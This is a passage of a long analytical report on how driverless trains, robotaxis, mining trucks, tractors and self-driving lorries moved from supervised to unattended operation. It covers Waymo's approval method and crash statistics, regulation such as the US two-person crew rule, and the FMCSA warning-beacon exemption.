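Like Britain's regulator, Japan's transport ministry wants trains without a driver to detect their own derailments, so that other trains can stop before reaching a blocked track. JR East is adapting sensors that currently measure vibration in the wheel assemblies and alert the driver to a fault. New software would use the same sensors to detect a derailment, without extra hardware on the train.

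JR East has not postponed its published Joetsu dates so far. In May 2023, JR East and JR West's *JR 東日本と JR 西日本は、新幹線の自動運転について技術協力します* (2023) gave the end of the 2020s for unattended empty trains and the mid-2030s for driverless passenger trains. These dates broadly match the later plan. JR East's more recent strategy page, *Transportation*, still includes driverless trains but gives no dates. The first deadline has not arrived yet, so there is little evidence about whether the company will meet the others.

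JR Tokai, a neighbouring company, has scaled back its plans, or at least clarified what it means by automation. The Japan Times (2023) reported that it aimed to introduce a driverless system on its line from Tokyo to Osaka in about 2028. In October 2026 the company announced that its first trains with automatic driving would enter service in July 2029. According to Jiji Press' *JR Tokai to Introduce 1st Autonomous Shinkansen Train*, drivers will still start the trains from stations and brake in emergencies, so these trains will keep their operators.

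### Europe's unfinished specifications

European railways want trains from different manufacturers to drive themselves across the continent using ETCS, the common signalling system. AutoHaul already uses a version of ETCS, so the signalling can support unattended freight. Running such trains on shared European lines is harder, because equipment from many suppliers has to work together in more varied conditions.

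The EU completed a common specification for supervised automatic driving (GoA2) in 2023. Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues explain in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* that the specifications for GoA3 and GoA4 remain incomplete, particularly for locating trains and detecting obstacles.

ETCS estimates a train's position by measuring how far it has travelled and correcting the result at transponders on the track. A train without a driver may need a more precise and continuous position, so engineers are adding satellite navigation and motion sensors. Obstacle detection needs cameras, laser scanners and other sensors that work in poor visibility. ETCS was not designed to handle obstacle warnings, so an added layer of software turns them into instructions to slow down or stop, leaving the core of ETCS unchanged.

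Engineers have to plan for degraded running, the railway term for operating when equipment has failed. A driver can often move a train slowly past a fault after speaking to a signaller. An unattended train has to detect the fault and stop safely, and a remote driver may then take control. But remote driving depends on a fast, reliable radio link, which the same fault may have cut off.

Europe's Rail, the EU research partnership, has chosen a quiet line about 20 km long in Czechia to test possible solutions. The line has modern signalling and several unprotected level crossings. Engineers have converted an old railcar to test obstacle detection, automatic braking and remote control. They also want to swap parts made by different companies to check whether the train still works.

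Gurnik and colleagues describe a plan to test equipment in the laboratory, install it on the railcar and then run trials on the line in early 2026, but they do not report how well it performed. Earlier European projects had shown that a prototype could combine ETCS with unattended driving. The Czech trials are designed to test whether this works with real crossings and bad weather. Even if they succeed on one quiet line, the system would still need testing in busy mixed traffic.

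### America's two-person crews

US freight railways are still arguing about whether a train needs one crew member or two. Technology helped reduce crews from about five people in the 1960s to two by the end of the 1990s, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA Proposed Rule Looks to Enhance Train Safety, Codify Train Crew Size*. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, finalised a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains.

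The Federal Railroad Administration said the rule would ensure that trains had enough staff and that railways managed the risks of one-person crews. Railways wanting to introduce such crews in the most complex conditions would first have to assess the hazards. The rule allows some smaller railways to use one-person crews if they notify the regulator and meet safety standards, METRO Magazine reported.

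The Association of American Railroads, which represents the largest freight companies, objected that there was little evidence linking crew size to safety, according to Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*. The regulator had dropped a similar proposal in 2019, saying that railways had a strong safety record without such a rule and that regulation could obstruct innovation, according to FreightWaves' *Federal Railroad Administration nixes proposed crew size mandate*. The 2024 rule reversed that position, and looks more like a precaution than a response to clear new evidence.

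Railways immediately challenged the rule in court (Stephens, 2024, *News Wire top stories of 2024, No. 9*). The largest companies later asked the Trump administration to repeal it (FreightWaves, *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*). In September 2025 a Republican congressman introduced a bill to repeal it (Progressive Railroading, 2025, *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule*). In May 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) proposed scrapping a separate 2024 rule on certifying signal workers, but the proposal did not cover train crews. The two-person requirement therefore appears to remain in force.

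While the rule restricting one-person crews remains in force, automatic driving will save American freight companies little in crew costs. They could still use it to save fuel or run trains more consistently, as JR East hopes to do with a driver aboard. Repealing the rule would make one-person crews easier to introduce, but companies running unattended trains would still have to deal with level crossings and breakdowns far from help.

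## Robotaxis

Robotaxis share ordinary streets with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, so removing the driver depends mainly on software that can detect and avoid them. Waymo has driven far more miles without a human driver than any other American company, and it publishes enough data for outsiders to check some of the results.

### Waymo's path to driverless service

Waymo began testing on public roads in 2009 and made its first driverless trip in 2015, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

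| Milestone | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored automatic running | 2009 | Cars begin driving themselves on public roads with an operator at the wheel |
| First unattended run | 2015 | One car completes a drive on public roads without a driver |
| Repeated tests without a driver | 2017 | Testing begins in the Phoenix area |
| Routine unattended service | 2020 | Members of the public can book driverless rides in Phoenix |
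| All service unattended | No date yet | Operators still ride in cars where Waymo is preparing new cities |

The 2015 drive took one passenger through Austin, Texas. Waymo did not begin driverless operation there until 2024, so the first drive was a poor guide to when operators could leave their vehicles.

Waymo began carrying passengers in Phoenix in 2017, mostly with operators aboard, and opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020. Reaching public driverless service in Phoenix therefore took about three years, plus any time Waymo spent testing in the area before it took passengers. Counting from 2009 gives about eleven years, but a supervised period should be measured within one domain, and Waymo did much of its early driving in California.

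That wait has no single end date, because Waymo was giving some driverless rides months before the general public could book one. In early 2020 it was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, of which 5% to 10%, or between 50 and 200, were driverless.

### Whether the wait is getting shorter

Waymo has expanded to recent cities much faster than to its first few. Its service began in San Francisco in 2022, in Los Angeles in 2023 and on a limited basis in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a press release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

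A company can open in more cities each year without spending less time on each one. If it started supervised driving in ten cities at once and spent three years on each, it would open in all ten in the same year. Measuring the time per city requires both the start date and the launch date, and Waymo's start dates are harder to find than its launch dates.

Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* reports that Waymo began running cars without an operator in the Detroit area in 2026. The cars had arrived the previous November. Only employees could ride at first. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, expected a limited service by the end of the year and a general opening in early 2027. If he is right, the wait in Detroit will be a little over a year, compared with about three in Phoenix. The wait has probably shrunk, but two cities are too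 few to establish a trend, and Detroit's end date is a forecast.

Waymo also expands faster after removing the operators than it used to. The mileage in this table comes from Waymo's published figures. The Insurance Institute's crash study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used some of these figures.

| City | Driverless service began | Driverless miles that year | Driverless miles to June 2026 |
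|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 74,000 (to September) | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 70,000 | 82.4 million (whole Bay Area) |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 140,000 | 67.1 million |
| Austin | 2024 | 555,000 | 21.1 million |

The first calendar years differ in length, so the comparison is rough. But Phoenix was still at only 454,000 driverless miles in 2022, two years after its launch. In Atlanta, a later addition, Waymo had driven more than 5.4 million by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026).

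Waymo took much longer to expand onto freeways than into new cities. Its driverless cars did not use freeways in any of the Institute's study areas through 2024, four years after the public launch in Phoenix, and in mid-2026 the company still described its freeway mileage as limited.

### How Waymo decides that the driver may leave

Waymo described its approval method in October 2020. Each decision covers one version of the driving system, on one type of vehicle, for one use in one operating domain. Approval for residential streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour does not extend to faster, busier roads. A major software upgrade or a significantly larger service area needs a new decision.

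Waymo divides the evidence into three layers. The first is hardware. Engineers write requirements for the brakes, steering, sensors and computers, including how each must perform after a fault, and then test the parts on benches, closed courses and roads. For example, if the main computer fails, a second one has to bring the car to a safe stop.

The second layer is the car's behaviour. Engineers list the hazards in the intended domain, test the software in scenarios based on them, and estimate how it would perform if Waymo deployed it there without a driver. They track collisions, compliance with traffic rules, and whether the car can finish its trips. A car that passes a collision test could still be unfit to run alone if it repeatedly gets stuck.

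Waymo compares its collision results with human benchmarks for similar conditions and gives most weight to crashes likely to cause severe injuries. It has also compared its software with a model of a sober driver who watches the hazard develop, a harder standard than the average motorist.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing a human driver with software removes many of the causes, such as speeding and drunk driving. The second is a better test of skill, though it depends on Waymo's simulator.

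The third layer is the company's operations. Waymo plans for breakdowns and encounters with the police, manages its test operators' fatigue, and keeps engineers on call at all hours who can stop some or all of the fleet.

All this evidence has to meet the standard of "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from automotive safety engineering. Waymo sets separate targets for different aspects of performance. No formula combines them, so it uses expert judgement to reach an overall view. Difficult questions go to the Waymo Safety Board, a group of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. Waymo has since published its acceptance criteria.

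Waymo therefore decides for itself when its cars no longer need human drivers, although some states also require a permit. Its executives have a commercial interest in removing the drivers. The danger is limited because Waymo starts with few cars in a small area and keeps control of the whole fleet, so it can withdraw the cars if its decision was wrong. A carmaker would find it much harder to withdraw cars it had sold to private owners.

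KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that Waymo paused rides in the city earlier in the year because of problems with flooding, updated the software to detect floodwater, resumed in September and opened to everyone in October. The risk of flooding had been missed or underestimated when the service was first approved.

### What replaced the closed track

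Because a robotaxi company cannot fence off its streets, it chooses where and when its cars face hazards.

Waymo limits where its cars drive mainly with a geofence, a boundary on a digital map. Its system will not accept a pick-up point, destination or route outside the boundary. Before cars drive themselves in a new city, staff map the streets where the company plans to operate, then adapt the software to the city's traffic signals and other local features. The map shows permanent features, but the car's sensors still have to detect everything that moves.

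Geofences can become very large. Waymo's Bay Area territory reached 350 square miles in November 2026, according to KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026). An area that size covers more than a few easy streets, but the company can still decide when to add a new district.

Speed limits make the task easier because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car at 65 miles per hour needs nearly seven times the braking distance of one at 25, so its sensors have to recognise obstacles from farther away. Waymo therefore sets a longer sensing range for highway driving than for residential streets.

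The limits that weather places on robotaxis are changing. Waymo's large early markets get almost no snow, so their crash records can't be used to judge how safely its cars drive in it. The company designed its sixth-generation system to work in wintry conditions and is testing it in Detroit, Minneapolis and other northern cities.

When the system can't handle the conditions, the car may keep driving for a while, pull off the road or stop where it is, depending on the fault and the traffic. Remote staff can give guidance when the car requests it, but the car must be able to handle anything urgent without them. A stopped car can obstruct traffic, and many may stop at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco.

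Crash reports offer limited evidence of this drawback. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares reports from American driverless fleets with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. The figures don't show whether the stationary driverless cars had stopped sensibly to avoid a collision or were blocking a lane.

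### Tesla, Baidu and Zoox

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Tesla opened its service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it. It gave its first public rides without these monitors seven months later, on 22 January 2026.

Seven months is very short, but it covers only the taxi service. Tesla owners had been supervising related software on the same streets for years, much as Paris Métro drivers supervised automatic trains long before their lines became driverless. If that experience counts, the period of human supervision lasted several years.

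Tesla also removed monitors from only some of its cars. The number of cars running without monitors in Austin peaked at 25 in late April 2026 and then fell to around 20, according to Quartz (2026). City officials put the whole fleet at roughly 50, so many cars probably still had monitors. Tesla first limited the unmonitored cars to a small part of South Austin, then roughly doubled their service area with each expansion.

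Tesla expanded its Robotaxi service to Dallas and Houston in April 2026. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) describes a Houston service area of about 24 square miles with two vehicles, citing counts by the monitoring group Robotaxi Tracker. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla opened a ride service in 2025 with a driver at the wheel because it lacked California's permits for driverless rides.

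A fleet of this size produces evidence slowly. If 20 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover about 1.1 million miles a year. Based on Waymo's estimate of human crash rates in Austin, they would need about ten months without an injury crash to show that they were safer than human drivers on that measure. They would need 16 years without a serious-injury crash to show the same for serious-injury crashes.

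Baidu, the Chinese internet company, opened robotaxi rides with safety drivers to the public in Beijing in October 2020. In August 2022 it received permission to charge for rides with no staff aboard in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. Beijing allowed driverless rides in one district in March 2023.

Amazon's Zoox built a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. The company began offering free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco that November. Because the vehicle has no driver's seat, Zoox did most of its supervised testing in ordinary cars fitted with its equipment.

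| Service | Passenger rides with staff aboard | Public rides without staff | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix | 2017 | 2020 | About 3 years |
| Baidu, Beijing | October 2020 | March 2023 | About 2½ years |
| Tesla, Austin | June 2025 | January 2026 | 7 months |
| Zoox, Las Vegas | None in its own vehicle | September 2025 | Not comparable |

These waits are biased towards successful companies, since they leave out those such as Uber and Cruise that shut down their programmes after serious accidents. Later entrants could also learn from Waymo, and by then regulators and passengers were more familiar with robotaxis. A short wait is therefore weak evidence that a company's cars are unusually safe.

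### Crash rates without drivers

Waymo has now driven far enough without operators to measure some of its crash rates. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas, more than four fifths of them since the start of 2025. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
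|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that American companies must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police reports and traffic estimates from the same counties, leaving out freeways. For both groups, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes, including crashes that were the other driver's fault. Outside researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation.

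The serious-injury result depends on a small number of events. A 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, implies that about 58 were expected and three happened. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. The count could also rise slightly, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and sets aside cases where it has not obtained the report in time.

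Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies with Level 4 cars. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then discarded two with no usable description, along with those that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving, which left 736.

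Many of the 736 crashes were trivial, so the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and at least two had to agree. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which an ordinary car would not have. They judged that 159 crashes, or 22%, were definitely or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles.

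| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo's own comparison, which includes about 21 million miles in Austin, shows 84% fewer injury crashes there.

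Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, while human mileage was spread differently, so the combined figure could be misleading. However, weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage lowers the benchmark only from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction only to 67%.

Both studies find the largest gains where a driver's own mistakes matter most. In the Institute's data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended only 40% less often, and that 40% difference could be due to chance. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%.

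No other company in the Institute's study published the mileage needed for such a comparison. The researchers found ten reportable crashes for Zoox, none recorded as driverless, but could not calculate a crash rate. Jang compares types of crash instead, which doesn't require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This fits Waymo's results, but the mix of crashes cannot show whether a company's cars crash too often overall. Jang also used a language model to classify the reports, and it assigned the right crash type only about three quarters of the time.

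### How far the choice of benchmark matters

The definition of a crash can reverse the result. If Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 reported crashes of Waymo's driverless cars in their final sample, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. If they had counted only the 25 they considered definitely reportable, the rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate. The first comparison is unfair because Waymo had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers used a count between these two, which is reasonable but subjective.

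One of their checks suggests they may have counted slightly too few crashes. The records mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they judged definitely reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. That makes about 180 of the 736 crashes, compared with the 159 they counted. This doesn't prove an undercount, because police may attend a minor collision simply because it involves a robotaxi. Raising Waymo's figure in the same proportion would still leave its crash rate 64% below the rate for human drivers.

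Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises its human benchmark to compensate. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% figure, a national estimate, may not suit every city. It doesn't adjust the benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes, and says human under-reporting in those categories probably makes its cars look worse than they should.

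The two studies differ most over San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the Institute's figure is 1.27. The under-reporting adjustment explains only part of the gap. Waymo used crashes in the county and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and more dangerous. The Institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city during the study. The two studies also cover different periods.

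Waymo's local weighting probably matches its driving better, but it makes the percentage reduction depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix mainly because the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

Even with good local data, differences in where and when Waymo and human drivers travel complicate the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the Institute's study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. That suggests Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. But 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and driving late at night is usually riskier.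 Waymo says it cannot adjust for time of day because the human traffic data are annual averages.

Critics can also object that the average human is a low standard, because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to show how its cars affect current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models, so vehicle age explains little of the gap. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

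Robotaxis have another advantage in injury statistics because they often travel empty. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, nobody was in the car. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did.

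Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive without passengers. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% before crashes rose overall. This understates its case for trips that replace human driving, because at its measured injury crash rate, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride, or that nobody would otherwise have made, could add to the total number of crashes even if the car drives carefully.

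Deaths are still too rare to show whether robotaxis have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. The Institute's study found no fatal crashes of Level 4 cars from 2021 to 2024, but at the human rate in those cities, Waymo's 50 million driverless miles would have produced only about one. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six, and even two fatal crashes would not quite rule out the human rate with 95% confidence. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category and does not publish a separate rate for them, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

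## Mining trucks, tractors, lorries and buses

Heavy vehicles of similar size and with similar sensors work both on closed sites and on public roads, so comparing them shows how much the location affects how long operators stay. The first commercial fleets of driverless mining trucks started work around 2008. In 2025, a lorry company began hauling freight on an American motorway with nobody aboard, but it put people back in its cabs within weeks.

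### Haul trucks in mines

Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, put driverless haul trucks to work at a copper mine in Chile in 2008. Rio Tinto started an automation programme the same year, which brought driverless trucks and later the AutoHaul trains to its iron ore operations in the Pilbara.

A haul truck carries rock from a shovel to a crusher or a dump and returns empty, on mine-owned roads that engineers have mapped. Central software gives each truck a route and reserves the stretch of road ahead of it, much as railway signalling reserves track for a train. The truck finds its position by satellite and checks for obstacles with radar or lasers.

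People still operate most of the shovels, bulldozers and graders that work near driverless mining trucks. These machines, and the pickups that staff drive around the site, carry transmitters that report their positions, so a truck can slow down or stop if their paths might cross. Only trained staff in equipped vehicles may enter the area where the trucks operate, and traffic rules determine who gives way. If someone enters without a working transmitter, the truck has only its own sensors to detect them.

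A mine has little need for a safety driver because it can test a truck with an empty cab in a part of the pit closed to everyone else. If the truck's software can't determine what to do, the truck can stop, and the mine loses a few minutes of haulage.

The financial case was strong too. The OECD's *How can automation contribute to energy efficiency and reduced environmental impact* (2018) reports that in 2016 each of Rio Tinto's driverless trucks worked about 1,000 hours more than a staffed one, and that loading and hauling cost 15% less per unit. If a staffed truck works 5,500 hours a year, 11 driverless trucks can do the work of 13 staffed ones.

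Only about 20% of Rio Tinto's nearly 400 trucks ran without drivers in 2017, nine years after the programme began. The company expected the conversions then under way to raise this to about 30%. Converting trucks and their sites takes so much capital that even a profitable mining company does it in stages. Komatsu and its American rival Caterpillar have since each equipped several hundred trucks to run without drivers.

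The published safety record consists largely of individual incidents. In 2014 a driverless truck and a staffed water cart collided at an intersection at BHP's Jimblebar mine in the Pilbara. The collision happened where staffed and driverless vehicles mix, the hardest part of the site to control. In 2019 a driverless truck hit a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, and the company said its automation had not failed. A comparison with staffed operation would need figures for how much each fleet worked, as with AutoHaul's derailments.

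### Tractors and excavators

Tractors have been able to steer themselves by satellite for more than twenty years, usually with someone in the seat. They move slowly and fields have no through traffic, but few farms control access as mines do. People without transmitters may be picking fruit in the next row.

In California, America's largest farming state by value, a workplace safety rule from the 1970s requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls". Monarch, a Californian company that made electric tractors, petitioned the state to let them work with nobody aboard. The state had allowed Monarch to experiment on a small scale, but the board that sets workplace safety standards rejected the petition in 2022.

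If a rule requires someone on board, a grower who buys a tractor that works alone still has to pay a person to sit in it, which cancels most of the saving. The rule applies equally to a sprayer in an empty orchard and a harvester surrounded by workers. A narrower rule could allow unattended work where nobody else is in the field, but someone would then have to keep people out.

In 2022, the US manufacturer John Deere announced a tractor that tills a field with nobody aboard while the farmer checks on it on a phone. In January 2025, it showed a second generation of the equipment, which included a large field tractor with 16 cameras, an orchard tractor and a dump truck for quarries.

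Building sites change from day to day and have many people on foot, so companies have started with repetitive digging in areas they can keep clear. Built Robotics has equipped excavators to dig trenches on their own. Bedrock Robotics, founded by former Waymo engineers, said in 2025 that it aimed to have excavators working without operators in 2026. These announcements don't show how many machines routinely work unattended.

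### Aurora's lorries in Texas

A motorway has no pedestrians, few junctions and clear lane markings, which makes it simpler than a city street in some respects. But a loaded lorry needs more room to stop than a car.

Aurora, an American self-driving lorry company, launched a driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. It planned to reach El Paso and Phoenix by the end of that year, according to *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks* (Hayek, 2026). Later in May, an observer returned to the driver's seat. Paccar, which built the lorries, had asked for this because they contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but said its system would still do all the driving and did not need the observer for safety.

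The lorries therefore had a person on board again, whatever the observer's duties were. No crash prompted the change. A lorry manufacturer has its own reputation and legal liability to consider, so a self-driving company that buys its lorries may need the manufacturer's consent as well as the regulator's before it can run them with nobody in the cab.

Aurora launched a second generation of driverless lorries in July 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). By late October, chief executive Chris Urmson had told shareholders that its system was hauling freight "with nobody behind the wheel" (Land Line, *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*).

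The size of the unattended fleet is less clear. *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), a notice from the US lorry and bus regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), says that Aurora had 109 heavy lorries in April. Hayek puts the number of self-driving lorries on the road in October at around 20. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, gives 30 as the starting point for Aurora's expansion. The figure of 109 probably includes lorries that still carry a person.

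Aurora reported more than 500,000 driverless miles between its launch and October 2026. It also told the regulator that 34 lorries had covered over 500,000 miles under a temporary waiver in the three months from October 2025 to January 2026. Most of the miles in those three months were therefore probably driven with someone aboard who was responsible for the lorry.

By the 3/r rule, 500,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above one per 170,000 miles. Aurora's planned growth would change that quickly:

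| Date | Aurora's target | Time to drive 272 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 200 lorries | 7 years |
| End of 2027 | 1,000 lorries | 16 months |
| 2030 | 30,000 lorries | 17 days |

The last column uses the minimum distance for fatal crashes and assumes that each lorry drives 200,000 miles a year.

The targets are ambitious. On 28 October Aurora said it had built more than 20 lorries that would soon join the fleet, and that it expected to be producing 20 a week in early December. If it started with 30, it would need about 17 more each week to reach 200 by the end of the year, unless it also began running some older lorries with nobody in the cab. Going from 1,000 at the end of 2027 to 30,000 three years later would take nearly 10,000 new lorries a year. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* regards the 2030 figure as more of a vision than a forecast.

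### Kodiak on private roads and motorways

Kodiak, another American company, offers a closer comparison between closed and open domains. Its lorries have hauled sand without drivers for Atlas Energy Solutions, an oilfield supplier, since around the start of 2025. They run on private roads in the Permian Basin, a remote oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. FleetOwner reports that Atlas is on course to have 100 of these driverless lorries by the summer of 2027.

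Kodiak's trucks still carried a "safety observer" on public motorways in October 2026. Kodiak had delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years with an observer aboard, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*. It planned to run IKEA's Dallas to Houston route without an observer by the end of 2026.

The private roads are rougher than a motorway, which makes driving on them harder in one respect. FleetOwner reports that Kodiak trains its system on one core dataset, then adapts it to unstructured sites or to motorways. The sand lorries still began running without operators nearly two years earlier, probably because they meet less traffic, travel at lower speeds and can stop without putting the public at risk.

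Kodiak measures its progress towards unattended motorway driving as a percentage. The score reached 96% in early October, up three points since the end of August and 12 since February. It would reach 100% in late November at the pace since August, or in late December at the pace since February. But Kodiak chooses what goes into the score, and the last few points may be the hardest. The company is also starting a new supervised period in California, where The Trucker reports that it received a permit in August 2026 to test with a safety driver.

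### The warning triangles

Lorry drivers also have duties other than driving. A federal rule requires a driver who stops on a motorway or its shoulder, other than for traffic, to put out three warning devices within ten minutes. These are usually reflective triangles, placed about 10 feet behind the lorry, 100 feet behind it and 100 feet ahead of it.

This costs almost nothing if a driver is already there. Without one, a company would have to keep someone within ten minutes of every point on the route. At 60 miles per hour, one roadside crew could cover 10 miles in each direction, so the 240 miles from Dallas to Houston would need about 12 crews on duty whenever a lorry was running. The crews would be affordable if their cost were spread over thousands of lorries, but not over 30.

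Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing lorries, applied in 2023 for an exemption to use flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab. The law allows an exemption only if the alternative is likely to be at least as safe as following the rule. The regulator refused the application in December 2024.

FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) gives the reasons. The companies had not specified the beacons precisely, yet they wanted an exemption for every operator of autonomous lorries in the country. Their evidence came from two studies.

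In Waymo's study, 48 people drove past a stopped lorry on a test track. Beacons did worst just after a curve in daylight, where 9 of 12 drivers noticed the lorry, compared with 12 of 12 when it had triangles. FMCSA called this significantly worse. But even if both warnings worked equally well, there is about an 11% chance that all three drivers who missed the lorry would be in the beacon group. The study was too small to show whether beacons work as well as triangles.

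Aurora parked a lorry beside a Texas motorway and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Slightly more of them responded to beacons overall, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. The beacons were tested for only 64 minutes in total. Neither study included a stopped lorry with no warning device, so drivers may have been reacting to the lorry itself.

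The regulator also raised a problem with the beacon's position. A triangle stands 100 feet behind the lorry, while the beacon is on the cab, perhaps 60 feet in front of the trailer's rear. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers that 160 feet in about 1.6 seconds, so drivers would have to see a beacon from farther away to get the same warning. On a bend, a lorry driver can also place a triangle where approaching traffic will see it. In the companies' favour, a beacon can start flashing immediately, whereas placing triangles may take ten minutes and requires someone to walk along the motorway.

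Aurora sued but dropped the case after the regulator granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025) set a three-month term, to be renewed unless a company broke the conditions or a safety problem emerged. In April 2026 Aurora applied for a five-year term, and the regulator agreed that October.

Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* reports that the exemption runs until 7 October 2031 and covers other companies operating Level 4 lorries if they notify the regulator first. According to Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, these companies must also switch the beacons on within five minutes, report relevant crashes within five days and file annual reports.

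Aurora's new application defined the beacons more tightly but relied on the same two studies from 2022. It added the record from the first three months of the waiver, when the beacons flashed for nearly ten hours in total without faults and no vehicle hit a stopped lorry that was using them. Ten hours without a crash rules out only rates above about one crash every three hours, so the record provides very little evidence about whether the beacons prevented collisions.

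The regulator had also changed how it treated missing evidence. In 2024 it refused partly because the companies had no data on a lorry lying on its side. In 2026 it accepted that beacons might fail then, but said it had no data suggesting that they failed more often than triangles. Government policy had shifted between the two decisions, and the transport secretary had described a race with China and promised to cut red tape. The requirement to report crashes should eventually produce better evidence, though only about stopped lorries.

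Beacons are a small part of lorry safety, but getting a lasting exemption took more than three and a half years from the first application. The rule did not prevent Aurora's early service, because an observer in the cab could put out triangles, but it would have made a large unattended fleet much more expensive. Other small duties may be noticed only after the driver has gone. Financial Express reports that driverless lorries on the Dallas to Houston route cannot sound their horns themselves, although drivers commonly use horns to warn someone who is drifting out of lane.

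### Drivers' objections

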